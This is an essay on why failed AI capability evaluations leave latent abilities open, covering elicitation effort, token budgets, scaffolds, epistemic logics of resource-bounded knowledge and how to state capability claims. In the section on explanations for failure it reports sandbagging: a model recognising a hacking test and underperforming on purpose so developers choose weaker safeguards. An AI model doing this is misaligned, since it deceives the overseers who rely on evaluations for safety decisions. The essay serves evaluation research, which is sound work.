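# Latent capabilities and failed evaluations: what limited compute and elicitation effort can show

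## What a failed capability evaluation leaves open

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do a task, not whether it tends to. Evaluators ask models to repair software, break into practice computer systems or answer expert questions, and they get a null result when a model does not show the ability they tested for. A null result can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has a latent capability, one that it does not show by default but would show with more computation, a different prompt, better tools or some further training. Developers and governments act on these results, so they need a way to tell these cases apart.

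Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026), in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, ran into the difficulty with a language model on a small computer in their laboratory. The model had to build simulation models of power converters, the circuits that change electricity from one form to another. It worked as an agent, meaning that a program called it repeatedly, carried out the actions it chose and fed the results back. The program ended each run once the model had produced 115,000 tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. One of the 48 runs passed. In 26 runs, the final file was still identical to the empty template because the agent had used up its tokens before writing anything to the file. Those runs scored zero, since an empty template meets no requirement.

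With twice the tokens, the model passed 32 of 62 runs, so it would have been wrong to conclude that it could not build a converter. But the token limit alone does not explain the failure, since a cloud-hosted model passed all 12 of its runs on the same kind of task under the smaller limit and used at most 49% of it. Li and colleagues say the limit may have been too low, the model may have handled the simulation software badly, or both.

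### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation consists of a task, a scaffold, an inference budget and a scoring rule. *MirrorCode*, a test of long programming jobs, illustrates all four clearly. It was built by the research group Epoch AI with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The task is to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent may run the original, observe its output and read the documentation.

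The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls it the harness. In MirrorCode, it provides a command line, a text editor and a tool for trying the code on sample tests, but no internet access. The inference budget is the compute a model may use on one task, here 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Under the scoring rule, the new program must match the original's output on every test, including tests the agent never sees.

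Any of these choices can turn a pass into a fail. The best attempts at gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They fail under strict scoring, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. Budgets matter as much. Many programming benchmarks cap spending at about $1–10 per task, while one large MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The current leaderboard's seven-day limit would have cut that run off.

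Evaluators also choose how much effort to put into elicitation, which is anything they do to a trained model to bring out its best performance. Its forms are described here roughly in order of increasing effort and expense. Rewording the prompt takes minutes. Providing better tools takes longer, because someone has to design and debug them. Repeated attempts need no new ideas but multiply the cost of running each task. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, needs suitable examples, training compute and the right kind of access to the model.

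In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software, in a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model a different scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, use this example to argue that evaluators routinely miss abilities that models have.

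### Six explanations for a failure

A model can fail an evaluation because the test is broken. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which an international network of government AI institutes tested two models on hacking puzzles where the agent must find a hidden string. One puzzle called a file encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, and this error caused four out of ten attempts to fail. On another puzzle, both agents failed all ten times because the test machine could not reach a file they needed, even though the file was online and opened normally in a browser.

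Graders can also fail. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examines a set-up in which AI judges vote on a mathematical solution. A judge that uses its whole token allowance on reasoning returns no verdict, so the solution can miss a majority even if no judge rejected it.

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. In the institutes' exercise, two agents made ten attempts at each of the 79 tasks in Intercode, the easier of the two puzzle sets. One agent had mixed results on 45 tasks and the other on 39. An evaluator who ran each task only once would have recorded some of these as failures, even though the agent could sometimes solve them.

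A model may fail an evaluation because the prompt, format or tools are wrong for it. Earlier language models were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes this to the model receiving text as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", without seeing the letters directly. On that account, the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% is another example of a result that may reflect the prompt, format or tools.

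A model may also refuse to do something it can do. The institutes' exercise included requests such as finding a fake passport, and because it tested safety, Seah and colleagues counted an outright refusal as a pass. In a capability evaluation, the same refusal would count as a failure, even though it would not show whether the model could have found the passport. Sandbagging, meaning underperformance that conceals what a model can do, is harder to spot because it looks like an honest attempt. Barnett and Thiergart describe the concern that a model could recognise a test of hacking skill and do badly on purpose so that its developer settles for weaker security.

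McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a low score at one tight budget may reflect the set-up more than the model. But when a model runs out of tokens, it is not always clear that the budget is to blame. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can package their abilities as cheap reusable programs, and the budget cut off 21 of its 60 runs. Repeating those runs with room to continue improved only some of them, and the paper treats keeping track of the budget as a capability in its own right. Agents can also stop too early. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post from METR, joelbkr points to a benchmark that allows ten hours for improving a small language model. Several of the agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score better.

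Finally, the ability may be absent. No single run can show this directly, but absence becomes more likely as evidence weakens the other explanations. One of the institutes' two agents, "Model E", comes fairly close to a clear case of absence. On Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, it hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures, but doubling the limit barely changed its success rate. Two rewritten prompts did not help either, and its transcripts contained long stretches in which it restated the same plan. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E ran out of tokens because it worked unproductively, which seems right on this evidence, at least for the scaffold they used.

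### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

To claim that a model can do a task is to claim that it does the task under at least one combination of prompt, tools, amount of training and token limit within the stated budget. One genuine success is enough to prove this. A failure rules out at most the combination that the evaluator tried, and a single failure does not fully rule out even that one, because the result depends partly on chance.

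Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation could still be improved.

Van Duijn and colleagues caution that passing one test does not establish a capacity, because a model may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut. MirrorCode therefore holds back about a third of its tests, so that an agent cannot pass with a table of stored answers. Epoch AI still cannot rule out that memory of the original programs helps. Even a genuine success shows only that an agent can do that particular task, so rebuilding one bioinformatics toolkit is not enough evidence that it can rebuild "large software projects".

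The asymmetry is real but narrower than the slogan suggests, and failures still have some value as evidence. Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing, which is hard to dispute for one failure under one set-up. They are more optimistic about evaluations for misuse by people, because evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. This is possible in principle, though they think current evaluations fall well short. Failed evaluations offer less assurance about a misaligned system acting by itself, because it might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

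Developers and governments both rely on this weaker kind of evidence. Developers defend the release of a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Such arguments often assume that a model which does not show a dangerous capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. They also commonly assume that milder warning signs will appear in tests before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea of a safety buffer stated openly in early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks and implicit in OpenAI's. Governments use evaluation results as shared evidence when they consider oversight or restrictions. A null result thus becomes a reason for lighter safeguards, which are inadequate if the ability was latent.

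### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows whether or not it shows, from performance, which is what the system does on a given occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who describes competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". In a standard test for young children, someone's chocolate is moved while he is out of the room, and the child must say where he will look for it. A child who answers wrongly may not grasp that other people can hold false beliefs, or may not have understood the question.

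Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unevenly to language models. In human psychology, it covers both a student who succeeds by cheating and one who knows the material but panics and fails. With language models, they write, researchers are "almost exclusively" sceptical of successes and accept failures without the same scrutiny. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always means a missing competence, and they suspect it comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too easily.

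Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, saw scores drop, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which those models did badly unless they could run code. Both groups accept that the models did badly on the shuffled version, but they disagree about whether counting is part of the ability being tested or an extra demand of the test. Running the same test more times could not settle that disagreement.

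Extra demands of this sort are one of three causes that Millière and Rathkopf list. Another is too little computation at the time of answering. The third is interference inside the network. For example, researchers have found small models that had already learned a general method for a type of addition, but older, memorised answers still interfered with it.

Accounts of the field's habit differ. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, whom *Representation in large language models* also cites, observe that evaluations of model capabilities often ignore the distinction between performance and competence, taking good scores as proof of competence and bad scores as proof of its absence. Millière and Rathkopf base the lopsidedness they describe on observation, not a count of papers, so it is hard to say which account is more accurate. The practical advice is the same either way. *Language Models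 as Models of Language* (2024) says the point "cuts both ways", so neither a good score nor a bad one is proof on its own.

Researchers disagree about whether a machine has a competence separate from its performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for it in the probabilities a model assigns to sentences rather than in the answers it gives when prompted. A model asked which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", can choose wrongly while assigning the correct sentence the higher probability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence more broadly, as the computational capacity to meet the standard of a task "under ideal conditions". This definition is too broad for an evaluator because it sets no limit on resources. With unlimited training, a model could be taught a subject it knows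 nothing about.

### Inference budget and elicitation effort

Estimating what the conditions require means counting the inference budget and elicitation effort separately. The inference budget is needed again for every task. Elicitation effort is the staff hours, training examples and training compute used once to find a way to bring an ability out. Li and colleagues doubled their token limit by changing a number, but each run that used the whole of the larger allowance could occupy the machine for about three hours. For Project Naptime, someone had to work out a better scaffold for finding memory errors, but others could then reuse the design. Repeated attempts draw on the inference budget, while searching through a hundred prompts for one that works is mostly elicitation effort. Fine-tuning can take a great deal of effort and then let the model do each task with little compute.

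A lone criminal may be unable to afford either the elicitation work or the cost per task, while a state can afford both. Barnett and Thiergart expect attackers to invest heavily in elicitation wherever a model offers them something new or saves them enough money. If a well-funded group publishes its method, or someone steals it, others who use it pay only the cost per task.

Studies seldom increase both compute and elicitation effort. McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the usual levels but deliberately kept their elicitation simple and general, without scaffolds built for each benchmark. The tests on Model E allowed five million tokens per attempt and tried two reworded prompts and some changes of tools and settings, but no fine-tuning. Its failures on Cybench are therefore fair evidence that more tokens alone would not have helped, but much weaker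 evidence about what a determined team could have elicited from it.

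## Implicit knowledge, algorithmic knowledge and the cost of working things out

In 1962, the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed a formal account of knowledge. Logicians call each way the world could be a possible world. The information that an agent (a person or a machine) has rules out some possible worlds and leaves others open. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every world that remains open. Someone who can see rain through a window knows that it is raining, because it is raining in every world that fits what she sees. Without a thermometer she does not know the temperature, because it is 8 degrees in some of those worlds and 12 in others.

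This definition makes every agent a perfect reasoner. A logical truth holds in all worlds, so the agent knows every logical truth. If some statements hold in all the open worlds, then whatever follows from them holds there too, so the agent also knows every consequence of what it knows. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, gives the example of Ola, who knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right amount of school gear, but she can't say whether the number of students is prime. The number is prime in every world where the school has 6,299 students, so under this definition Ola already knows that it is prime. To find out, she could divide 6,299 by each of the 22 primes up to 79 and check that there is always a remainder.

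Soysal repeats an argument by Bjerring and Skipper that the problem remains even if we assume that agents know only the obvious consequences of what they know. Suppose an agent knows whatever follows from its knowledge in one simple step. It then knows the result of that step, so it also knows whatever follows from the result in one more step, and so on. Since a long proof is a chain of simple steps, the agent knows the conclusion of every proof, just as it would under the original rule.

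### A state with an algorithm in it

Perfect reasoning is a harmless assumption for some purposes. In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi pointed out that designers of computer networks ascribe knowledge to the machines from outside, without assuming that a machine can work out what it knows. The assumption of perfect reasoning fails once a machine has to act on its knowledge. They therefore kept the possible-worlds notion, calling it implicit knowledge, and added a second notion for what an agent can compute.

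Their model describes an agent at a given moment by its local state, which consists of the information it has (its local data) and the procedure it uses to answer questions (its local algorithm). An expert and a novice blackjack player who have seen the same cards have the same data, but the expert will use a better algorithm to decide whether to draw another card.

The agent implicitly knows a statement p, written Kp, if p is true in every situation in which the agent's local state would be the same. The agent also has an algorithm that it runs on p and the agent's data, and that must stop and output "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of p, written Xp, if the output is "Yes".

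"No" means that the agent does not know p to be true, not that p is false. A blackjack player who has seen only a few cards should get "No" for "the next card is an ace", even if the next card is an ace. "?" means that the agent could not compute whether it knows p. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, later described "No" more loosely, as the output when the agent can compute that p is false, so both definitions appear in the literature.

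The algorithm is part of the agent's state because requiring only that some algorithm give the right answer would be too weak, since one always does. If one program outputs "Yes" to everything and another outputs "No" to everything, one of them is right about p. Almost any agent could run both, but it learns nothing about p from them unless it knows which program to trust. Halpern and colleagues conclude that having an algorithm includes knowing when to use it.

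An algorithm is sound if it outputs "Yes" only when Kp holds and "No" only when Kp does not hold. For an agent with a sound algorithm, Xp implies Kp. Without soundness, X is closer to belief than to knowledge, because the algorithm can output "Yes" when the agent's information does not settle whether p is true. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always outputs "?" never gives a wrong answer.

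A complete algorithm never outputs "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, X and K coincide and the agent is logically omniscient again. Most real algorithms can't meet this standard, so Halpern and colleagues also define completeness for a limited set of questions and data. They connect completeness with expertise, treating an agent as more expert the less often its algorithm outputs "?".

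| Output of a sound algorithm | Algorithmic knowledge (X) | Implicit knowledge (K) |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Present | Present |
| "No" | Absent | Absent |
| "?" | Absent | Present or absent |

The absence of X therefore doesn't show which of two quite different cases applies, and neither does a failing evaluation score. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model, without tools, for the middle name of someone who appears nowhere in its training data, and then for the product of two 20-digit numbers. The model scores zero on both questions. It lacks the information to answer the first, and no amount of extra computation would supply it. The second question contains enough information to determine the answer, but the model's procedure did not find it. The 26 power-converter runs that ended with an empty template look more like "?" than "No".

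Language models make the difference even harder to see because they are not sound. A model may give a confident wrong answer to either question, whereas a sound algorithm would output "No" to one and "?" to the other. The evaluator then needs other evidence to tell which kind of failure occurred.

### Putting a limit on the algorithm

The definition of X requires the algorithm to stop but sets no time limit. Soysal objects that an agent could then know something that would take it an unlimited amount of computation to work out. A baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate the ball's path does not know where it will land. The objection is right about the definition, although Halpern and colleagues had seen the issue. They require the algorithm to finish within one "round", and they suggest spreading longer computations over several rounds. But the modeller chooses how long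 a round lasts, and Xp does not record that choice.

Duc, in *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, includes the time limit in the notation. Kˣp means that the agent, if asked about p, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within x units of time. When x is zero, the agent has the answer at once and knows p explicitly. Duc says that the agent knows p implicitly if Kˣp holds for some finite x, however large. This sense of implicit knowledge is narrower than K in the 1994 model, where an agent's information can settle a question that the agent has no procedure for answering.

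Three rules govern Duc's basic system. An agent that can derive p within x units of time can also derive it within any longer time. An agent that can derive both p and "p implies q" in some finite time can derive q in some finite time. An agent can eventually derive every theorem of the system. An agent can therefore know all the premises of an argument at time zero without knowing the conclusion, so the system avoids logical omniscience. The agent is still rational in the sense that it would reach the conclusion if it kept reasoning.

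To estimate how long that would take, Duc uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. An agent can check whether a statement in simple propositional logic follows from what it knows by going through every combination of true and false values for the statement's parts. A statement of length l has at most 2ˡ combinations, and the time needed to check each one depends on how much the agent already knows. At length 10 the limit is 1,024 combinations, and at length 40 it is about 1.1 trillion. With the same knowledge and method, an agent could therefore check the shorter statement at once but might never finish checking the longer one.

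The word "reliably" in Duc's definition excludes luck, as Duc (2001) explains in the section *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* of *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*. A shooter may hit a target a kilometre away by accident, but that does not mean he has the ability to hit it, since nobody could count on him to do it again. Similarly, an agent with many procedures might happen to pick the one that solves a problem quickly, but to know the answer within x units, it must be able to select a suitable procedure for the question.

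Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, doubt that the formal system achieves this. They read knowledge in n steps as only what the agent could achieve if it chose the right line of reasoning, and an agent that chose badly might have nothing after n steps. They also object that Duc leaves the cost functions unspecified. The first objection is partly unfair, because Duc's verbal definition rules out lucky choices, but none of the three rules shows how to check that an agent would choose well. If an agent may not use a good method, we learn little about it from an estimate of the resources that method needs.

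### Where to draw "easy"

Duc's notation defines a separate kind of knowledge for every value of x, while people normally just say they know something. Soysal therefore picks one limit, ε. An agent believes p if its algorithm outputs "Yes" within ε units of time, and knows p if the algorithm is also right about p. Ola knows that 38,624 is not prime even if she has never thought about it, because she can see at once that it is even, but she does not know that 38,629 is prime if she would need three weeks to check.

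The limit also blocks the argument that an agent who knows the obvious consequences of what it knows must know all the consequences, because the time needed for each step adds up. Suppose ε is three seconds and an agent needs two seconds to confirm each of two statements. It knows both statements, but confirming that both are true together could take more than four seconds, in which case it does not yet know the combined statement.

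For ordinary knowledge, Soysal sets ε at a few seconds, which leaves unclear cases between a few seconds and three hours. Soysal accepts this, following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who thought that people draw the line somewhat arbitrarily and in different places in different situations. This is a reasonable account of how people use the word "know", but it works less well for deciding whether a machine can do something, because moving the line can reverse the answer.

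Counting logical steps would avoid having to choose a time limit. Bjerring and Skipper's model treats a consequence as trivial if a short proof leads to it. Soysal objects that proof length is a poor guide to difficulty. A short proof can be hard to find among all the steps one could try, and someone who remembers the result of a long proof can state it immediately.

Computer scientists often count a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, gives polynomial time as an example of how to model "feasible" knowledge. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues more generally that how efficiently one can compute something matters to philosophy, including to the problem of logical omniscience.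 Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for logics based on polynomial time. In its stronger version, whenever a logic contains the true claim that an agent knows a statement, a polynomial-time method must be able to construct a proof of the statement from that claim. They show that the usual logics of knowledge fail this test unless P equals NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

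Polynomial time has the advantage of not depending on the speed of the computer. But it describes how a method's running time grows with the size of the input, so it cannot determine whether answering a particular question is feasible. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of length n runs in polynomial time but is too slow to be useful. And for any single question, such as whether 6,299 is prime, there is a program that stores the answer and prints it in one step.

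The least arbitrary limit comes from outside the agent. *Why explicit knowledge is not enough* uses the time available for the next move in chess, and the outfielder's limit is the time before the ball lands. These limits vary by situation, but nobody has to invent them. An evaluator can likewise base a limit on the time and money that a particular user of a model would have.

### The factors of a large number

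Artemov and Kuznets give factoring the product of two very large primes as a standard example of where logical omniscience fails. The number contains all the information needed to find its factors, but that does not make the calculation feasible. The steps are easy to count for trial division, which divides the number by 2 and then by each odd number from 3 upward until one leaves no remainder.

The number 10,403 is 101 × 103. Trial division by 2 and then by each odd number from 3 upward finds a factor on the 51st division, when it reaches 101. At ten seconds per division, a person would need eight and a half minutes, which is too long to count as knowledge under Soysal's limit of a few seconds, but a computer needs far less than a second.

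The product of two 50-digit primes has about 100 digits. The smaller prime is at least 10⁴⁹, so finding it by trial division takes at least 5 × 10⁴⁸ divisions. At a trillion divisions per second, this would take about 1.6 × 10²⁹ years, roughly ten billion billion times the age of the universe. Each extra digit in the smaller prime multiplies the work by about ten.

The two cases are identical in terms of K, because a number's factors are the same in every possible world, so anyone who has the number implicitly knows them. In Duc's notation, with one division as the unit of time, an agent that uses trial division has Kˣ, where x is 51 for the first number and at least 5 × 10⁴⁸ for the second. Checking proposed factors of the second number is easy, since long multiplication of two 50-digit numbers takes only 2,500 single-digit products.

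The enormous figure applies only to trial division, however. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat found another method, which looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. For 10,403, the first square to try is 102², or 10,404. It exceeds the number by 1, which is also a square, so 10,403 is 102² − 1², or (102 − 1) × (102 + 1). Fermat's method finds the factors in one attempt, compared with 51 for trial division, but it is this quick only when the two factors are close together. For large numbers in general, modern methods are much better than either, and they can factor a typical 100-digit product within hours on an ordinary computer.

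As in evaluations, it is easier to show that an agent can work something out than to show that it can't. Counting the steps of one method shows that the answer takes at most that many steps, but showing that an agent cannot reach it in time requires a lower bound that covers every method it might use. Duc proposes using such bounds to infer what an agent cannot reliably know, and gives encrypted messages as an example. The bound in that example is an assumption, because nobody has proved that factoring has no fast method. Evaluators usually don't have even an assumed lower bound for their tasks.

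### Usable information

K and X are all-or-nothing, but an agent can also get part of the way to an answer. Information theory's standard measure of partial answers is Claude Shannon's mutual information, the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This measure has its own version of logical omniscience, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) replace this reader with one whose computing power is limited.

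They start with a set V of prediction methods that the reader may use. Each method f looks at some evidence x and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The penalty for a prediction is −log f[x](y), which is zero if the method was certain of the right answer and grows as the probability it gave that answer falls. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve:

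Hᵥ(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here "inf" stands for the lowest value the methods can reach or approach, and E for the average over cases. Hᵥ(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for a reader who sees no evidence. The usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference that the evidence makes:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y | ∅) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be free to ignore the evidence, so the result is never negative.

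An encrypted message shows what the restriction changes. Suppose a general sends a long order, padded with random characters, that is equally likely to mean attack or retreat. The general encrypts it with RSA, a system in which anyone may know the public key used to encrypt messages, but decryption needs a private key that depends on the factors of a large number. The ciphertext and the public key together determine the original text, so they remove all the uncertainty, which is one bit, for a reader with unlimited computing power. A reader whose methods can only interpret ordinary language can do no better than a coin toss, before or after seeing the ciphertext. That reader's uncertainty stays at one bit, so the usable information is zero.

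Suppose instead that the padding is badly designed, and a slightly better reader can guess the order correctly 75% of the time. If this reader assigns 75% probability to its guess each time, its average penalty is about 0.81 bits, and the ciphertext gives it about 0.19 bits of usable information. This reader implicitly knows the answer as fully as the others did. V-information measures how much of that answer the reader's methods can extract.

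Decrypting the message raises the usable information from about zero to one bit for the reader of ordinary language, even though the ciphertext and key already determined the message. This cannot happen in Shannon's theory, where processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Xu and colleagues argue that allowing such increases is an advantage for machine learning, since much of what a neural network does is turn raw input into a form from which a simple method can read the answer.

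How informative the measure is depends on the choice of V. For a fixed public key, there is a short, fast program that contains the private key. If V is the set of all fast programs, it includes this one, so the measure counts the message as readable even though nobody without the key could have identified that program. The same problem arose with the two trivial programs, where a suitable algorithm existed but the agent did not have it. The example avoids this problem because its V consists of methods for interpreting language, which exclude the decryption program.

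A search that misses the best method in V leads to the opposite error, an underestimate of the usable information. Any method in V that an evaluator finds has an average penalty at least as high as the lowest one possible. If the no-evidence uncertainty is known, subtracting the method's penalty from it therefore gives a minimum for the usable information. The true figure could be much higher if the evaluator searched badly. Xu and colleagues can estimate V-information from samples with a guaranteed margin of error, but that guarantee assumes the search finds the best method in V for those samples.

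### From formal agents to trained models

The distinction between information and procedure also applies to language models, but the two are harder to separate there. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold both facts and ways of using them, and the prompt can add either. Halpern and colleagues note a milder form of this difficulty in cryptography, where one can treat a key as part of the data or as part of the decryption algorithm. They leave the choice to the modeller.

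A larger difference is that a logician writes down the agent's algorithm and derives what the agent knows from it, whereas an evaluator sees only the model's outputs and has to guess what procedure produced them. That procedure may also vary between attempts, though logicians have studied randomised algorithms too. A trained model also has no obvious set of possible worlds, so K needs a new definition before anyone can apply it to one.

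The form of the question also matters. Soysal criticises the 1994 model for treating knowledge as something shown only by answering questions, and takes two counterexamples from Stalnaker. An experienced outfielder can run to exactly where the ball will come down but could not say where that is, and a shrewd chess player may find the right move without being able to explain it. Either would fail a written questionnaire. Similarly, a model that fails to describe a flaw in a program might still be able to write working code that avoids it.

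An evaluator can also change the algorithm. In the 1994 model, an agent can use different algorithms at different times and may develop a new one from information it receives. An instruction to work step by step may lead a model to use a different procedure on the same facts, and fine-tuning changes the weights. Each change produces a new state with its own X, so a "?" in one state does not imply a "?" in the next. Duc's x measures only the resources needed to run a procedure. The work of finding a better procedure, as Fermat did for factoring, is elicitation effort, which none of these theories measures.

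Some changes give an agent new data as well as a new method. An eavesdropper who receives the private key can read the general's order, but this does not show that the eavesdropper could have read it before. Duc counts looking something up or asking an expert as legitimate ways to derive an answer, which suits a theory of what an agent can find out. An evaluator who gives a model a search engine would have to decide whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with the search engine.

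Halpern and colleagues observe that the sender of an encrypted message is mainly uncertain about whether an eavesdropper has an algorithm that can break the code, since the sender already knows what the eavesdropper has received. An evaluator with full access to a model is in much the same position, because they can inspect the weights and the prompt but not the procedures that someone might get the model to run.

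## Stating the capability claim together with its budget

Whether the claim "the model cannot build a power converter" is true depends on what people may do to help the model, how much they may spend and how often the model has to succeed. An evaluator can make the claim testable by fixing five things before the evaluation starts. The table does this for the power-converter experiment described earlier, with an illustrative success rate of one half.

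| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The language model on the laboratory's small computer |
| Task and success condition | Build a simulation of a power converter that passes the experiment's checks |
| Allowed elicitation | The existing agent program and prompt, unchanged |
| Budget | Per task: 115,000 tokens. One-off: no extra staff hours, training examples or training compute |
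| Success rate that counts | At least half of all runs |

On these terms, the model seems to lack the ability, because it passed only about 2% of its runs. When only the token limit is doubled, it passes about 52%, which just reaches the threshold, though a margin that small could be luck. If the required success rate is 90%, it falls short under both token limits. These verdicts don't contradict each other because each is about a different claim.

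The budget needs separate figures for development and for each task, because people can spend more on one to reduce the other. Suppose a better scaffold costs $10,000 to develop and cuts the cost of each task from $100 to $10. Someone with one task would not build it, but someone with a thousand tasks would save $80,000. Readers could not work this out from a single total.

The list of allowed elicitation methods should also specify what access people have to the model. A customer of a chatbot company can usually change only the prompt, but someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can also read the model's probabilities and retrain it.

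### One procedure or all of them

With the five parts in place, the positive and negative claims are:

- **Can:** there is at least one allowed procedure, within the budget, under which the model succeeds at the required rate.
- **Cannot:** under every allowed procedure within the budget, the model succeeds at less than the required rate.

Suppose the evaluator allows ten prompts, four scaffolds and three sampling settings, which makes 120 combinations. The negative claim covers all 120, and testing each one 50 times would take 6,000 runs. If the evaluator allows any prompt at all, there are too many combinations to test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The evaluator then has to argue that the untested prompts would do no better than the tested ones, or narrow the claim. A narrow claim is easier to establish but gives less information about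 what a determined user could achieve.

Allowing more procedures or a larger budget can let a model do a task it otherwise could not, but it never makes the model unable to do a task it could do before. If a model really cannot do a task on a generous budget, it also cannot do it on a tight one, so it makes sense to test negative claims at the largest budget that matters.

However, the positive claim has a loophole, because "any prompt" includes a prompt that contains the answer, just as the set of all fast programs includes one that contains the private key. The evaluator can close it by ruling out procedures that supply the answer and by counting all the resources used to find a procedure toward the one-off budget. If someone found a prompt after 300 hours of trial and error, all 300 hours count, even if pasting the prompt takes a second.

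Success conditions can contain the same two kinds of claim. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives it in *at least one* of two tasks that reproduce the original context, such as completing the Wikipedia text from the point where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model usually answers *all* four questions about it correctly, where the questions vary in wording and direction. A model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club.

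GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning before answering). Across the models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It could therefore be accurate to report either that a model "does not know" a quarter of these facts or that it "has" nearly all of them. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess and switched thinking off when they measured encoding, but a hundred words of context may still have helped a model guess. The high figures are also for facts from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to include in training data.

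### What it means for a model to "try"

A model can give the right answer without using the ability in question. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, its answer doesn't show that it can add. Harding and Sharadin use this example in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* to argue that reliable success under some set of conditions is not enough for having a capability. They compare the model to a man who seems to distinguish Ming vases from forgeries but has memorised which vases in the test are genuine.

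Their solution adapts an old analysis of human abilities, which says that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

A model tries to add, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. This does not require intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test that needs only the model's answers. The evaluator checks that the answer changes when something relevant to the task changes, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as replacing "+" with "plus". A model that is following an instruction to output 57 will still answer 57 when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, so it was not trying to add.

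To apply the account, an evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model did not try, and calculates the success rate on the rest. The model has the capability if the rate is high enough under any possible set of conditions. An evaluator who concludes that the model lacks the capability is therefore making a claim about all possible conditions after testing only some of them.

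Suppose a model refuses 99 requests in 100 and carries out the other one perfectly. Discarding the refusals raises its success rate from 1% to 100%. Harding and Sharadin think that, for harmful abilities, training a model on human ratings of its answers mostly makes it try less often without making it worse when it does try. But a user would need about 100 requests to get one result from the refusing model, so the refusals should count toward the budget per task. Harding and Sharadin also warn against firm conclusions when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

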